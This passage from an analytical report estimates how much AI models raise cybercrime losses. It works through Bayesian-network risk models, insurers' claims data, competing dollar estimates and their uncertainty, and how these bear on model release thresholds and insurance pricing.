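The short-run argument has better evidence for its mechanism than for its effect on losses. Glasswing has produced a growing backlog of reported flaws, but VulnCheck's count does not show criminals widely exploiting the flaws Anthropic found. Defenders may also never reach the long run. If a much more capable model appears every six months and defenders need a year to benefit from each one, they will always be catching up with the latest model.

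### Bayesian networks

A loss model can include links between factors by using a Bayesian network. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, January 2026), a report from the University of California, Berkeley, recommends these networks for estimating AI cyber risk. Each node is a variable with several possible states. An arrow from one node to another means the first influences the second, and a table gives the probability of each state of the second node for every state of the first.

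Their worked case is phishing. The nodes include the AI's writing skill, the credibility of the email, technical filtering and the speed at which defenders adapt. The final node is whether an employee opens a malicious email. Jackson and colleagues draw the network but don't calculate a risk from it, so the numbers here are invented:

| AI's writing | Email filter | Chance that the employee opens the email |
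|---|---|---|
| Expert | Strong | 10% |
| Expert | Weak | 30% |
| Ordinary | Strong | 2% |
| Ordinary | Weak | 10% |

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the attacker's AI writes like an expert, and half of all firms have strong filters. The employee opens the email with probability 60% × 20% + 40% × 6% = 14.4%, where 20% and 6% are the probabilities with and without expert-level writing. If a new test shows that the AI does write like an expert, the probability rises to 20%. The network can also be used to infer causes from effects. If the employee has opened a malicious email, the probability that an expert-level AI wrote it is (60% × 20%) / 14.4% = 83%.

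So far, the two causes are independent. We now add an arrow from the AI's writing to the filter, because better phishing leads firms to buy better protection. If expert-level writing raises the share of firms with strong filters from 50% to 70%, the employee opens an expert-level email 16% of the time instead of 20%. With this response included, expert-level writing multiplies the risk by 2.7 rather than 3.3.

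A Bayesian network includes one factor's effect on another only if the modeller draws an arrow for it. SaferAI describes its models as Bayesian networks but treats the factors as independent. A standard network also can't contain a loop, such as attacks leading to better defence, which then changes the number of attacks. The modeller has to create separate nodes for each period so that, for example, attacks in January affect defences in June, which affect attacks in July.

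Each extra arrow requires more data. A node with four states and three parents of four states each has 64 combinations of parent states. Each combination needs three probabilities, since the fourth must bring the total to 100%, so this one node needs 192 probabilities.

Where data are scarce, Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it came from an imaginary sample. Suppose an expert estimates a 30% success rate, with enough confidence for the estimate to count as six successes in 20 attempts. If researchers then observe six successes in ten real attempts, the combined estimate is 12 in 30, or 40%. The result depends on how much weight the expert's estimate gets, which is a matter of judgement.

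The main advantage of a Bayesian network over Monte Carlo simulation is that it makes dependence between factors explicit and lets an analyst update every node when one piece of evidence changes. Jackson and colleagues prefer networks partly because simulation typically needs historical data, but this overstates the difference, since Murray and colleagues ran simulations on ranges that experts provided.

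Analysts still lack much of the evidence they need to fill in the network. Records of AI-assisted attacks are sparse, and there is no standard way to turn a test score into a probability. Even good test results may not hold against real attackers. In one study that Jackson and colleagues cite, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing emails without a false alarm. An analyst can't simply use 97.25% as the filter's detection rate, because criminals can check their emails against a similar model and rewrite the ones it detects.

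### Risk thresholds

AI companies' safety frameworks set capability thresholds that would require stronger safeguards. Jackson and colleagues object that most of these thresholds rely on undefined words such as "meaningful" and treat risk as yes-or-no. A few include numbers, such as a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks (from the developer Magic) or events that cause over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage (from xAI).

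The baseline is another weakness. Many companies compare a new model with existing AI rather than with no AI, so each in a series of small increases may stay below the threshold. If each of five successive models raises expected losses by 20%, losses end up at 1.2^5, or about 2.5, times their original level.

Jackson and colleagues instead propose a network that calculates the probability that risk is "low", "medium", "high" or "intolerable", and updates it as evidence arrives. In money terms, a company might agree to add safeguards if the chance that its model raises annual losses by more than $1 billion exceeds 5%. A new test result could move that chance from 3% to 6% and trigger the safeguards, even if the model's most likely effect was still small. The company could also vary one node at a time to see which capability or defence affects the result most.

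A threshold of this kind is only as reliable as the probability behind it. As one check, the researchers propose entering the data available before a known incident and seeing whether the network predicts it. Their examples include a 2025 extortion campaign in which a criminal with limited skills used an AI agent against 17 organisations. But a single incident can't show whether the correct forecast was 10% or 40%, so the check would need many incidents.

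Jackson and colleagues think society should decide how much risk is acceptable, partly because the companies that release AI models do not bear most of the losses. A network cannot determine that level. Governments or companies would also have to decide in advance what measures to require if the risk exceeds it, such as closer monitoring or a delayed release.

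## Testing the estimates against insurance claims

Testing a forecast of cyber losses requires records of many real incidents, which insurers have. Insurers also know how many firms they cover, so they can calculate how often an average client suffers a loss. Police and security companies usually know only how many victims come to them.

Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) defines frequency as the number of claims per policy and severity as the average cost per claim. Multiplying the two gives the insurer's average claims cost per policy, which is the closest measure of expected annual loss in recorded data. Frequency rises if AI increases the number of attackers, the number of attempts, or the share of attempts that succeed, but claims alone don't show which of these changed. Severity corresponds to the loss per successful attack, but includes only the insured part of that loss.

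### Coalition's claims for 2025

Coalition's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) covers more than 100,000 policyholders around the world. Claims became slightly more common in 2025 and much cheaper:

| Type of claim | Frequency | Severity | Cost per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | Up 3%, to 1.54% | Down 19%, to $116,000 | Down 17% |
| Business email compromise | Up 15% | Down 28% | Down 17% |

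In business email compromise, a criminal gets into a firm's email account, often to prepare a fraud. The last column is the product of the other two. For all claims, 1.03 × 0.81 = 0.83, so the average cost per policy fell from about $2,140 to $1,790.

On these figures, AI did not raise Coalition's losses enough to outweigh everything else that changed in 2025. But the fall in severity may disappear as the 2025 figure is updated. Coalition's *Insights from Our 2025 Cyber Claims Report* (2025) put the average loss for 2024 at $115,000, while a 19% fall to $116,000 in 2025 implies a 2024 average of about $143,000. Either the 2024 claims became a quarter more expensive after the first count, as legal and repair bills arrived, or Coalition changed its method. If later bills explain the difference and the 2025 claims grow by the same proportion, their average will reach about $144,000, about the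 same as for 2024.

The fall in the severity of email compromise claims also follows a 23% rise in 2024. That rise was partly due to more expensive legal services, which have nothing to do with attackers' skill. Over the two years combined, severity fell by about 11%.

### How much of the change is noise

Suppose Coalition insured 100,000 firms throughout 2024 and 2025, and claims arrived independently. A claim frequency of 1.54% would mean 1,540 claims in 2025, up from about 1,495 in 2024. The standard error of the change is √(1/1,540 + 1/1,495), or 3.6%. The 95% interval around the 3% rise therefore runs from a 4% fall to an 11% rise, so the true frequency may not have changed. A 30% rise in all claims, sustained for a year, would have an interval of about 22% to 39% and would be very unlikely to be chance.

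The estimate for email compromise is noisier because there are fewer claims. Coalition reports that email compromise and funds transfer fraud, in which criminals use deception or hacking to obtain a payment, together made up 58% of claims. If email compromise alone made up about 30%, its claims rose from 400 to 460. The interval around that 15% rise is 1% to 31%, which barely excludes zero.

Woods reports a larger increase of 30% in late 2025, which continued into 2026. How convincing that is depends on how long it lasted:

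| Period with a 30% rise | Claims before and after | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 100 and 130 | 0% to 69% |
| Half a year | 200 and 260 | 8% to 56% |
| A full year | 400 and 520 | 14% to 48% |

These intervals are too narrow if one campaign or software flaw hits many policyholders at once. If every incident produced five claims, the margin of error on the annual change in all claims would grow from 7 percentage points to 16.

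Severity is noisier than frequency because a few large claims can shift the average. If losses are lognormal with σ = 2, as in the earlier example, the average of 1,540 claims has a standard error of 19%, and the change between two years has a standard error of about 26%. The reported 19% fall could easily be due to chance. Policy limits cap the largest payments, so σ is probably lower for insured losses. At σ = 1.5, the standard error of the change is about 10%, and a 19% fall would be borderline significant.

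A single insurer's claims are also too few to test an estimate for a narrow scenario. Murray and colleagues' model of ransomware against small firms has a baseline of about 128 successful attacks a year. Their most likely values for late-2025 AI raise this to about 284. An insurer that covered 1% of the firms at risk would expect its claims from these attacks to rise from 1.3 a year to 2.8. It could easily receive two claims in a year at either rate. Only a change across many kinds of attack would show up clearly in one insurer's annual figures.

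### Deciding which claims involve AI

Woods argues that AI's effect differs by type of crime and is greatest where criminals can most easily automate what they already do. Coalition's overall claim frequency stayed fairly stable from 2022 to 2025, but email compromise, in which criminals can now use AI to search stolen inboxes, rose at the end of that period. Coalition's *Risk Intelligence Briefing* (2026) also distinguishes crimes where AI has caused spikes in claims from those where it hasn't yet.

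This pattern fits what one would expect if AI were responsible, but other changes in criminals' methods could produce it too.

The insurer At-Bay (2026) draws a similar conclusion from weaker evidence. It publishes an index of how often its clients claim for financial fraud:

| Year | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index | 100 | 140 | 155 | 156 | 158 |

At-Bay suspects that AI contributed to the index's 58-point rise, but 40 of those points came between 2021 and 2022, and ChatGPT was released only at the end of November 2022. From 2023 to 2025, while the models improved greatly, the index rose by 2%. The number of ransomware groups behind At-Bay's clients' claims grew from 16 in 2021 to 44 in 2025, and At-Bay credits AI with bringing in new criminals. But that number would also rise if police broke large groups into smaller ones or if At-Bay's business grew,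 since an insurer with more claims will encounter more groups.

Insurers rarely know whether an attacker used AI. At-Bay found out in one case because the criminals boasted during ransom negotiations that AI was analysing the stolen files. Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* that Allianz Commercial found most insurers aren't set up to track claims involving AI. Businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk, but it isn't among the 20 largest causes in the claims data.

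Allianz now sorts AI losses into four types. Only one, "AI-accelerated" loss, covers deepfake fraud and automated attacks. The others are harm done by a firm's own AI systems, disputes over how firms govern or describe their AI, and outages made worse by reliance on AI. A count of AI claims that mixed all four would be no use for estimating how much AI helps attackers. Chubb's *Risk Management* page describes AI as a multiplier of existing risks, so a claim for AI-assisted fraud is still filed under fraud, and Chubb would expect few separate AI claims.

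Victims' reports to the police have the same weakness. Hinton cites an FBI figure of $893 million for Americans' losses to AI-related cybercrime in 2025. Total losses reported to the FBI rose 26%, or about $4.3 billion, to $21 billion, according to *US cybercrime losses hit $21bn as SMB coverage gap persists* (Rosanes, 2026). Even if AI caused all of the $893 million, it would explain only about a fifth of the rise. The true share could be higher, because victims often can't tell that AI wrote an email, or lower, because some of those frauds would have succeeded without it.

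### The surge of October 2026

Coalition's 2025 claims predate the strongest hacking models, which began with Mythos Preview in April 2026. More recent data come from clients of the insurance broker Marsh, who reported 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October 2026, compared with 48 in the last two weeks of May, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026). If the incidents were independent, the ratio of 2.2 would have a 95% interval of 1.6 to 3.1, so the rise is more than random variation. However, the comparison covers only two fortnights, and Marsh's clients may have been unlucky in the second. Marsh's Meredith Schnur attributes "a significant number" of the incidents to AI, but also blames organisations for taking longer to contain attacks.

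Reuters surveyed 16 security, technology and insurance companies about the same month, and many put the increase in breaches between 30% and 100%. The results, in Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026), are less uniform than the headline:

| Company | October 2026 compared with October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Sygnia | Attacks tripled |
| Kroll | Incidents up 72% |
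| Rapid7 | Incidents up 41%, severe incidents level |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents up 27% |
| Sophos | Incidents flat, billable hours up 23% |
| Huntress | Incidents flat |

The companies in this survey help firms that have been attacked, but unlike insurers, they don't have a fixed number of clients against which to compare their counts. Sygnia turned victims away because it had no staff available, and those victims presumably called other companies, so one attack could be counted in several companies' requests for help. Counts of incidents handled are less prone to this double counting, but they rise when a company hires staff or gains customers.

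Rapid7's figures also show why incident counts alone can mislead. If one in ten of its incidents was severe the year before, and severe incidents cost $1 million each while ordinary ones cost $20,000, then a 41% rise made up entirely of ordinary incidents would raise total losses by only about 7%. Insurers' reports on 2026 should show whether the surge appears in claims per policy, but the full cost of the October attacks will take longer to emerge.

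### What a rise in email fraud would do to insurers' costs

Coalition has warned that AI-assisted attacks could increase claims and premiums as email compromise and financial fraud become more common (Underhill, 2026, in *Coalition*). Coalition's published averages give a rough idea of the size of that effect.

Suppose again that email compromise makes up 30% of claims, which leaves 28% for funds transfer fraud. A 28% fall from $35,000 puts the average email compromise at about $25,000. Coalition found that 52% of transfer frauds began with a compromised inbox, with an average loss of about $112,000. In every 100 claims, with a total cost of $11.6 million, the two crimes would then contribute:

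| Claim | Number | Total cost | Added by a 30% rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email compromise | 30 | $0.75 million | $0.23 million |
| Transfer fraud that began in an inbox | 15 | $1.6 million | $0.49 million |

Claims costs would rise by $0.7 million, or about 6%. An insurer that passed this on in full would raise premiums by at most 6%, and by less if its other costs stayed the same. The calculation assumes that transfer fraud grows in line with email compromise. If criminals broke into 30% more inboxes but could not launder more money, claims costs would rise by only 2%.

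### Chubb's claims and falling premiums

Chubb's figures differ from Coalition's. Among Chubb's American clients, claim frequency fell substantially between 2020 and 2022 for firms of every size. It has generally risen since for small and large firms and stayed steadier for medium-sized ones. Severity was stable for small firms, rose considerably for medium-sized firms and rose most for the largest.

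Much of that rise in severity may come from lawsuits rather than attacks. Chubb attributes it partly to interrupted business and partly to the cost of lawsuits over data breaches and privacy. In one cyber claim that involved no attacker, thousands of people complained that a firm's website tracked them without consent, and the settlement came to about $6.5 million. Chubb finds that severity is lower and has been more stable in Europe, where such lawsuits add little to claims. AI-assisted criminals can attack firms on both continents, so the much steeper rise in America probably has some other cause as well.

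Cyber insurance prices have fallen despite warnings about AI. *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate* (Recamara, 2026) reported this finding from the rating agency Moody's in September. By December, another agency, S&P, judged that American rates had levelled off after 13 quarters of decline and might rise in the second half of 2027 (Rosanes, 2026, *US cyber rates plateau after 13 quarters of decline*).

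Insurers cut prices to win customers from each other, so falling prices don't necessarily mean that they expect smaller losses. S&P reports that combined ratios, which compare claims and expenses with premiums, are rising worldwide, so prices have fallen relative to costs. Rising ratios alone aren't evidence of more attacks, because price cuts also raise them. If an insurer pays $50 in claims for every $100 of premium and cuts its prices by 10%, the same claims rise from 50% to 56% of premiums.

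Chubb says premiums lag behind claims because an insurer sets the price before it knows the cost. Prices in 2026 therefore mostly reflect attacks from before the strongest models were released. Total premiums can also grow while rates fall, if more firms buy cover. The research company GlobalData forecasts that global cyber premiums will grow 6.9% to $16.6 billion in 2026 and 10% in 2027, according to Insurance Journal.

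### Losses that claims leave out

Insured firms differ from typical firms. Coalition's *2025 Cyber Claims Report* (2025) states that its policyholders have 73% fewer claims than the industry average, which Coalition credits partly to its security services and partly to how it selects the firms it insures. If that gap still held in 2025, Coalition's claim frequency of 1.54% would correspond to an industry average of about 5.7%. If criminals use AI to attack more firms, the extra victims may mainly be firms with weaker defences, and Coalition's claims would then understate AI's effect.

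An insurer's claim frequency can change because its mix of clients changes, even if crime does not. At Chubb, large American companies make several times as many claims per policy as small ones. If small clients make 1.5 claims per 100 policies and large ones make 10, increasing the share of large clients from 1% to 3% raises overall frequency by 11%, which is more than the margin of error for Coalition's annual change.

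Policies also exclude some losses. Wire fraud can fall into a gap between cyber and crime insurance (Snape, 2026, *Wire fraud exposes the gaps between cyber and crime coverage*), and it is one of the crimes where AI may help most. RAND researchers read insurers' regulatory filings and found that some insurers exclude AI losses but most don't mention them (Hinton, 2026, *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*). If insurers extend these exclusions to AI-assisted attacks, recorded claims could fall while losses rise, and policyholders would have a reason not to look for signs of AI.

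Claims data leave out losses smaller than the deductible. If AI let criminals steal $5,000 from each of 1,000 more firms, all with $10,000 deductibles, the firms would lose $5 million and their insurers would pay nothing. Very large losses can be missing too. The $6 billion theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 equals more than a third of a year's cyber premiums worldwide, but it had no effect on the average claim at an insurer of small businesses.

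Defences changed over the same period. Coalition's *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) reports that initial ransom demands rose 47% in 2025, to more than $1 million, while a record 86% of victims refused to pay. If 20% of victims had paid the year before, and payments kept pace with demands, the expected ransom per attack would have risen by only about 3%. Coalition also recovered $21.8 million of stolen money, or about $14,000 for each of the roughly 1,540 claims assumed above. If Coalition subtracts recoveries before calculating severity, better recovery could hide a rise in theft.

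Insurers influence these defences by requiring security measures or charging lower premiums to customers who have them. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance research body, examines how well this works and cautions that market conditions may make it less effective. Falling premiums are a plausible example, since an insurer competing for customers has less power to insist on better security.

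### A comparison group for AI

Claims could have stayed roughly flat even if AI helped attackers, because better defences could have offset its effect. Nobody can observe what claims would have been without AI, but suppose better defences alone would have cut claim frequency by 15% in 2025. Frequency actually rose by 3%, so AI and any other new threats would have multiplied it by 1.03 / 0.85, or about 1.2. A 15% fall is possible, given how far Chubb's frequencies fell between 2020 and 2022.

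Limited adoption could also make a real effect too small to detect. If AI tripled the success rate in 3% of attempts, total successes would rise by 6%, which is within the margin of error for Coalition's annual frequency. Because some criminals already used AI in 2024, a comparison with that year measures only the additional effect of newer tools and wider use.

To isolate AI's effect, an insurer needs a comparison group of policyholders whom the same criminals could attack, but with less benefit from AI. It can begin by comparing types of crime within its own claims. If email compromise was 30% of Coalition's claims in 2025, all other claims together fell by about 1%, so email compromise rose 17% relative to the rest, with a 95% interval from about zero to 37%. AI may also assist the other crimes, which would make this estimate too low. The estimate would be too high if criminals switched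 to email fraud from other kinds of crime.

Comparing firms with different defences partly avoids that problem. At-Bay found that clients with older email filters had worse outcomes than before, while users of one product that analyses the language of messages did better. It suggests that the older filters don't work well against more sophisticated, AI-assisted fraud. But the firms chose their own filters, and those that buy newer ones may be more careful in other ways.

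A stronger design would follow two groups of firms before and after a particular AI-assisted method appears. The phishing service EvilTokens exploited Microsoft logins, so firms that use another company's email could serve as the comparison group. Suppose claims per 1,000 firms rose from 10 to 14 among Microsoft users and from 8 to 9 among the others. Claim frequency rose by a factor of 1.4 in the first group and 1.125 in the second, so the estimated effect is 1.4 / 1.125, or about 1.24. The estimate is sound only if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, which the insurer can check against earlier years. It would also include the effect of the parts of the criminal service that work without AI. To separate those parts, investigators would have to look for traces of AI in every claim, using the same checklist.

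## How far the estimates diverge and why

Claims data can't yet isolate AI's effect on losses, so the published estimates come from models and surveys. Their dollar figures range from about $100 million to over $100 billion a year. Most of this gap comes from differences in what researchers counted, but some of it is real disagreement.

The broadest estimate comes from Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They start from Lukosiute and colleagues' estimate of $500 billion a year for all cybercrime and calculate that an AI model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year if anyone could use it through the developer's servers.

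| Scenario and source | AI and access | Baseline | Statistic | Ratio to baseline | Dollars a year | Comparable with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware, small firms (Murray and colleagues, simulated panel) | Late 2025, unrestricted | About 2023–2025, no useful AI | Mode | 2.5 | $103 million in total ($8.8 million to $1.75 billion) | Other ransomware rows |
| The same | Both benchmarks solved, unrestricted | The same | Mode | 5.7 | $196 million in total ($30 million to $2.9 billion) | Other ransomware rows |
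| The same, human panel | Both levels | The same | Ratio of means | Much higher than the simulated panel's | Not published | Other ransomware rows, ratio only |
| First major worm of the year (Halstead and Righetti, model) | 25% of lone professionals can write elite exploits; open weights | 2026, no further AI progress | Expected damage | Not published | $1–10 billion added (each group's range spans a factor of 10 to 100) | Other worm rows, roughly |
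| All data-damaging worms, median expert | The same | The same | Expected damage | 4.5 | From $15 billion to $67 billion | Other worm rows |
| All data-damaging worms, median superforecaster | The same | The same | Expected damage | 3.3 | From $10 billion to $33 billion | Other worm rows |
| All cybercrime (Anterola and colleagues) | Mythos Preview, open to the public | Early-2026 estimate | Single estimate | 1.14 | $67.9 billion added ($13.6–136 billion) | None |
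| Coalition's claims, if email fraud rises 30% | Not specified | 2025 | Average cost per policy | 1.06 | About $110 added per policy | None |

The ratios of 2.5 and 5.7 come from multiplying most likely values, because Murray and colleagues publish their own ratios, which compare means, only in a chart. The last row is an illustration based on Coalition's claims. No insurer appears to have published a projection of AI's effect in dollars.

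### How the $67.9 billion arises

Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among ten types of attack. For each type, they multiply the number of extra attempts with AI by their success rate and the loss per success. For password phishing, they assume 80 million attempts a year at baseline, 20% more with AI, a 12% success rate and a loss of $10,000, which gives $19.2 billion.

| Type of attack | Baseline loss | Extra attempts | Success rate at baseline | Success rate of extra attempts | Added loss |
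|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password phishing | $80 billion | 20% | 10% | 12% | $19.2 billion |
| Simple malware | $40 billion | 15% | 10% | 12% | $7.2 billion |
| Business email compromise | $85 billion | 15% | 17% | 20% | $15.0 billion |
| Ransomware, small firms | $55 billion | 10% | 20% | 30% | $8.3 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft, large firms | $150 billion | 10% | 50% | 60% | $18.0 billion |
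| Four types of elite attack | $90 billion | 2–5% | 10–20% | 1% or less | $0.2 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | | | | $67.9 billion |

The researchers chose these values and call them illustrative. They also adjusted the baseline losses to add up to $500 billion, and some of those losses don't fit other evidence. The figure for small-firm ransomware implies 100,000 successful attacks a year. If ransoms made up a fifth of the loss, as in Murray and colleagues' model, small firms would pay $11 billion a year in ransoms, but Chainalysis traced only $892 million in ransom payments worldwide in 2024. The elite attacks include a "strategic national-scale compromise" that costs $10 billion and succeeds 1.2 times a year, which would mean more than one attack on the scale of NotPetya every year.

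AI test results have little effect on the total. The 60% success rate against large firms comes from tests on AISI's simulated network "The Last Ones", which Mythos Preview took over in six of ten attempts. If the model had failed every time, the total would still be $49.9 billion.

Anterola and colleagues also multiply success rates for the separate steps of an attack, and get 8.4% instead of 60%. The 8.4% uses Murray and colleagues' baseline values for people who attack small firms without AI, while the 60% is an AI model's result on a practice network. Anterola and colleagues treat the two figures as conflicting estimates of the same quantity, but the figures measure different things, so the gap between them is weak evidence of how much AI helps. Using 8.4% would reduce the total to $52.4 billion.

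The assumption about which attempts benefit from AI matters more. Anterola and colleagues apply the higher success rates only to the extra attempts, but existing criminals would presumably use AI too. If their success rates rose to the same levels for every type of attack except the elite ones, the added loss would be about $164 billion.

### Differences in scope and real disagreements

Small-firm ransomware is the only crime for which two of these models give separate figures. Anterola and colleagues' baseline of $55 billion is about 530 times Murray and colleagues' $104 million. Most of that gap exists because Murray and colleagues count only about ten groups that use one method. Scaling their result from the 100 people in those groups to all of the roughly 3,000 people working as ransomware affiliates gives about $3 billion. The remaining 18-fold gap is a disagreement about how much small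 firms lose, and Chainalysis' ransom total supports the lower figure.

The two models also disagree about AI's effect on this crime. Anterola and colleagues' ratio is 1.15, compared with 2.5 for Murray and colleagues, even though Anterola and colleagues assume a stronger AI. If existing attackers also got the higher success rate, Anterola and colleagues' ratio would be 1.1 × 1.5 = 1.65, closing about half of the gap on a logarithmic scale. The other half is real disagreement, since Murray and colleagues' inputs imply larger increases in the number of attempts, the success rate and the loss per success.

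For worms, the main disagreement is about the baseline. Halstead and Righetti use the survey's answers about a $10 billion worm to calculate that the first such worm of the year has an expected cost of $2.4 billion for the median expert and $990 million for the median superforecaster. Both are far below the $15 billion and $10 billion that the two groups gave for all worms. Smaller worms probably explain little of the difference, because Halstead and Righetti expect the largest attacks to cause most of the damage. If AI multiplied the lower baselines by the same factors as the chance of a $10 billion worm (3.5 for experts and 3 for superforecasters), it would add about $6 billion and $2 billion a year, in line with the worm model.

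Other gaps in the table reflect differences in what is being estimated, not disagreements. The ransomware totals are modes, and the corresponding means are probably several times higher. The baselines also differ in their assumptions about existing AI. Murray and colleagues assume attackers get no useful help from it, while Halstead and Righetti assume that AI stops improving. Anterola and colleagues describe their baseline as "no-AI", but it rests partly on a survey from 2025, when some criminals were already using AI.

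### How uncertainty accumulates

Suppose an analyst multiplies four quantities and is 90% sure that each is within a factor of three of its estimate. If the errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of *s* on a logarithmic scale, their variances add, so the product's standard deviation is √(4*s*²) = 2*s*. The product is therefore within a factor of 3² = 9 of its estimate, with 90% confidence. An estimate of $900 million would have a range from $100 million to $8.1 billion.

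Shared assumptions widen the range. If each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the logarithm is 4*s*²(1 + 3ρ). With lognormal errors, this gives:

| Correlation between errors | 90% range, either way | Mean divided by median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Factor of 9 | 2.4 |
| 0.2 | Factor of 16 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | Factor of 32 | 9.3 |
| 1 | Factor of 81 | 35 |

Errors in the factors are likely to be somewhat correlated when the same expert estimates every factor from the same test results. As the last column shows, these shared errors also raise the expected annual loss, because it is a mean, and multiplying factors that are all too high raises a mean more than multiplying factors that are all too low reduces it.

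Testing a shared assumption can therefore be more useful than measuring a single factor. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 and comes entirely from one shared assumption. Learning the truth about that assumption would narrow the range from a factor of 32 to a factor of about 5. Measuring one of the four factors exactly would narrow it only to a factor of about 8, even if the analyst used the result to correct the other three.

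### What ratios hide

Errors in the baseline loss may cancel in a ratio, but they carry over into a dollar total. Suppose an analyst knows the baseline loss to within a factor of nine and AI's effect on it to within a factor of two. If the errors are independent, the analyst knows the loss with AI only to within a factor of ten, since √((ln 9)² + (ln 2)²) ≈ ln 10. In the worm survey, the experts' and superforecasters' ratios for total damage were fairly close, at 4.5 and 3.3, although both groups probably set the baseline far too high.

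Ratios leave out the size of the baseline. Multiplying small-firm ransomware losses by 2.5 adds about $150 million a year, while multiplying all cybercrime losses by 1.14 adds $68 billion. A ratio for all cybercrime also averages over crimes that AI affects very differently.

Small differences between ratios close to one can also mislead, because the added loss is the baseline times (R − 1). If existing criminals benefit too, Anterola and colleagues' overall ratio rises only from 1.14 to 1.33, but the added loss more than doubles.

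### Which unknowns matter most

The table ranks the main unknowns by how far each could move a dollar estimate. The spreads come from different models, so the order is approximate.

| Unknown | Highest value divided by lowest | Source of the spread | Most useful measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use the AI | About 420 | Added loss with open weights ($136 billion) or vetted customers only ($0.32 billion) | Audits of how many criminals get past the developer's checks |
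| Success probability | 34 | Small-firm ransomware, late-2025 AI | Trials against active defenders; records of failed attacks |
| Number of attackers | 16 | The same | Investigations that count groups and their members |
| Baseline loss | 10 | All cybercrime | Victim surveys with the same questions in many countries |
| Attempts per attacker | 8 | Small-firm ransomware, late-2025 AI | Activity of the same groups before and after they adopt AI |
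| Recovery cost | 7 | The same | Audited costs from a random sample of victims |
| AI-assisted defence | 2.2 | Cuts of 0–75% in the loss AI adds through less skilled attackers | Claims from similar firms with and without AI defences |
| Score on "The Last Ones" | 1.4 | No successful runs or six in ten | More runs |

Of these factors, the test score has the smallest effect, but it is the only one researchers can measure cheaply for each new model. Errors in the baseline matter much less for the ratio alone, where the most important unknowns are how many more attempts criminals make with AI and how much more often those attempts succeed.

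Data on the frequency of attacks are particularly limited. *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026) notes that researchers have widely studied the size of cyber losses, especially for insurers, but that estimates of their likelihood remain largely qualitative. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a search for the yearly number of AI-enabled attacks on financial firms with at least 1,000 employees. No public source had complete data, even for these large and closely regulated firms.

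Anterola and colleagues also rank the missing evidence, rating the baseline and the effect of access restrictions as highly important and the division of losses among types of attack as less so. This ranking is reasonable for the total, because the added loss is 12–24% of the baseline for every type except elite attacks. The division matters more to a defender choosing which attacks to prevent.

### Whether the ranges would change a decision

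A developer might refuse to release a model that would add more than a certain loss per year. Anterola and colleagues use $1 billion as a benchmark, based on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The comparison is loose, since SB 53 counts damage from a single incident. Lukosiute and colleagues calculate how large a rise in cybercrime would reach this and two higher limits:

| Limit on added loss per year | Rise that reaches it | Public release of Mythos Preview ($13.6–136 billion) |
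|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.2% | Above the limit |
| $10 billion | 2% | Above the limit |
| $100 billion | 20% | Could be above or below |

The range of $13.6–136 billion reflects only uncertainty about the baseline. If AI-assisted defence also cut the added loss from less skilled attackers by 75%, the low end would fall to about $6 billion, so the result for the $10 billion limit could change too. At the $1 billion limit, public release fails across the whole range, mainly because the limit is so strict. A better estimate of the baseline would almost certainly not change that decision.

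The case for releasing the model only to vetted customers is less clear-cut. Anterola and colleagues estimate that this would add $0.32 billion a year to expected losses, or $0.06–0.63 billion across the baseline range. They assume that vetting prevents 99.9% of the added loss from the least skilled attackers and 99.5% from those one level up. If vetting failed to prevent 2% of the added loss from both groups, the total would be about $1.2 billion, which is above the limit. Nobody has published measurements of these shares, so an audit that measured them could change the decision.

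Some release rules don't use dollar estimates. Jackson and colleagues list AI companies' thresholds. OpenAI's depend on what a model can do. Google's refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale" but gives no figure, so Google would have to choose one before it could use a loss estimate to decide whether a model crosses the threshold.

Anterola and colleagues propose that a developer add safeguards once the lower end of the confidence interval for a model's success rate on "The Last Ones" is above zero. They want to avoid a decision that depends on one lucky run, but with the type of interval they chose, a single success always puts the lower end above zero. The result also depends on the number of runs, since a model that succeeds 5% of the time would trigger safeguards with a probability of 40% in ten runs and 79% in 30.

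An insurer can correct its prices each year, which makes some errors less serious. An insurer with 100,000 policies and Coalition's average claims cost of about $1,790 per policy would be about $48 million short in a year if it set prices for a 6% rise in claims costs and they rose by 33%. If the rise came from more frequent claims, the insurer should see it in its own data within a year and could charge more at the next renewal.

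Raising prices the next year helps an insurer less after a worm that hits thousands of clients at once. Suppose a $10 billion worm would cost the insurer $500 million, and a reinsurer offers to cover that loss for $100 million a year. If AI met the condition in Halstead and Righetti's survey, the median expert's 41% chance of such a worm would put the expected loss at $205 million, so the cover would be a bargain. The median superforecaster's 15% would put it at $75 million, so on expected cost alone the insurer should decline. The two estimates lead to different decisions because the groups disagree about the baseline risk, even though both think AI roughly triples it.
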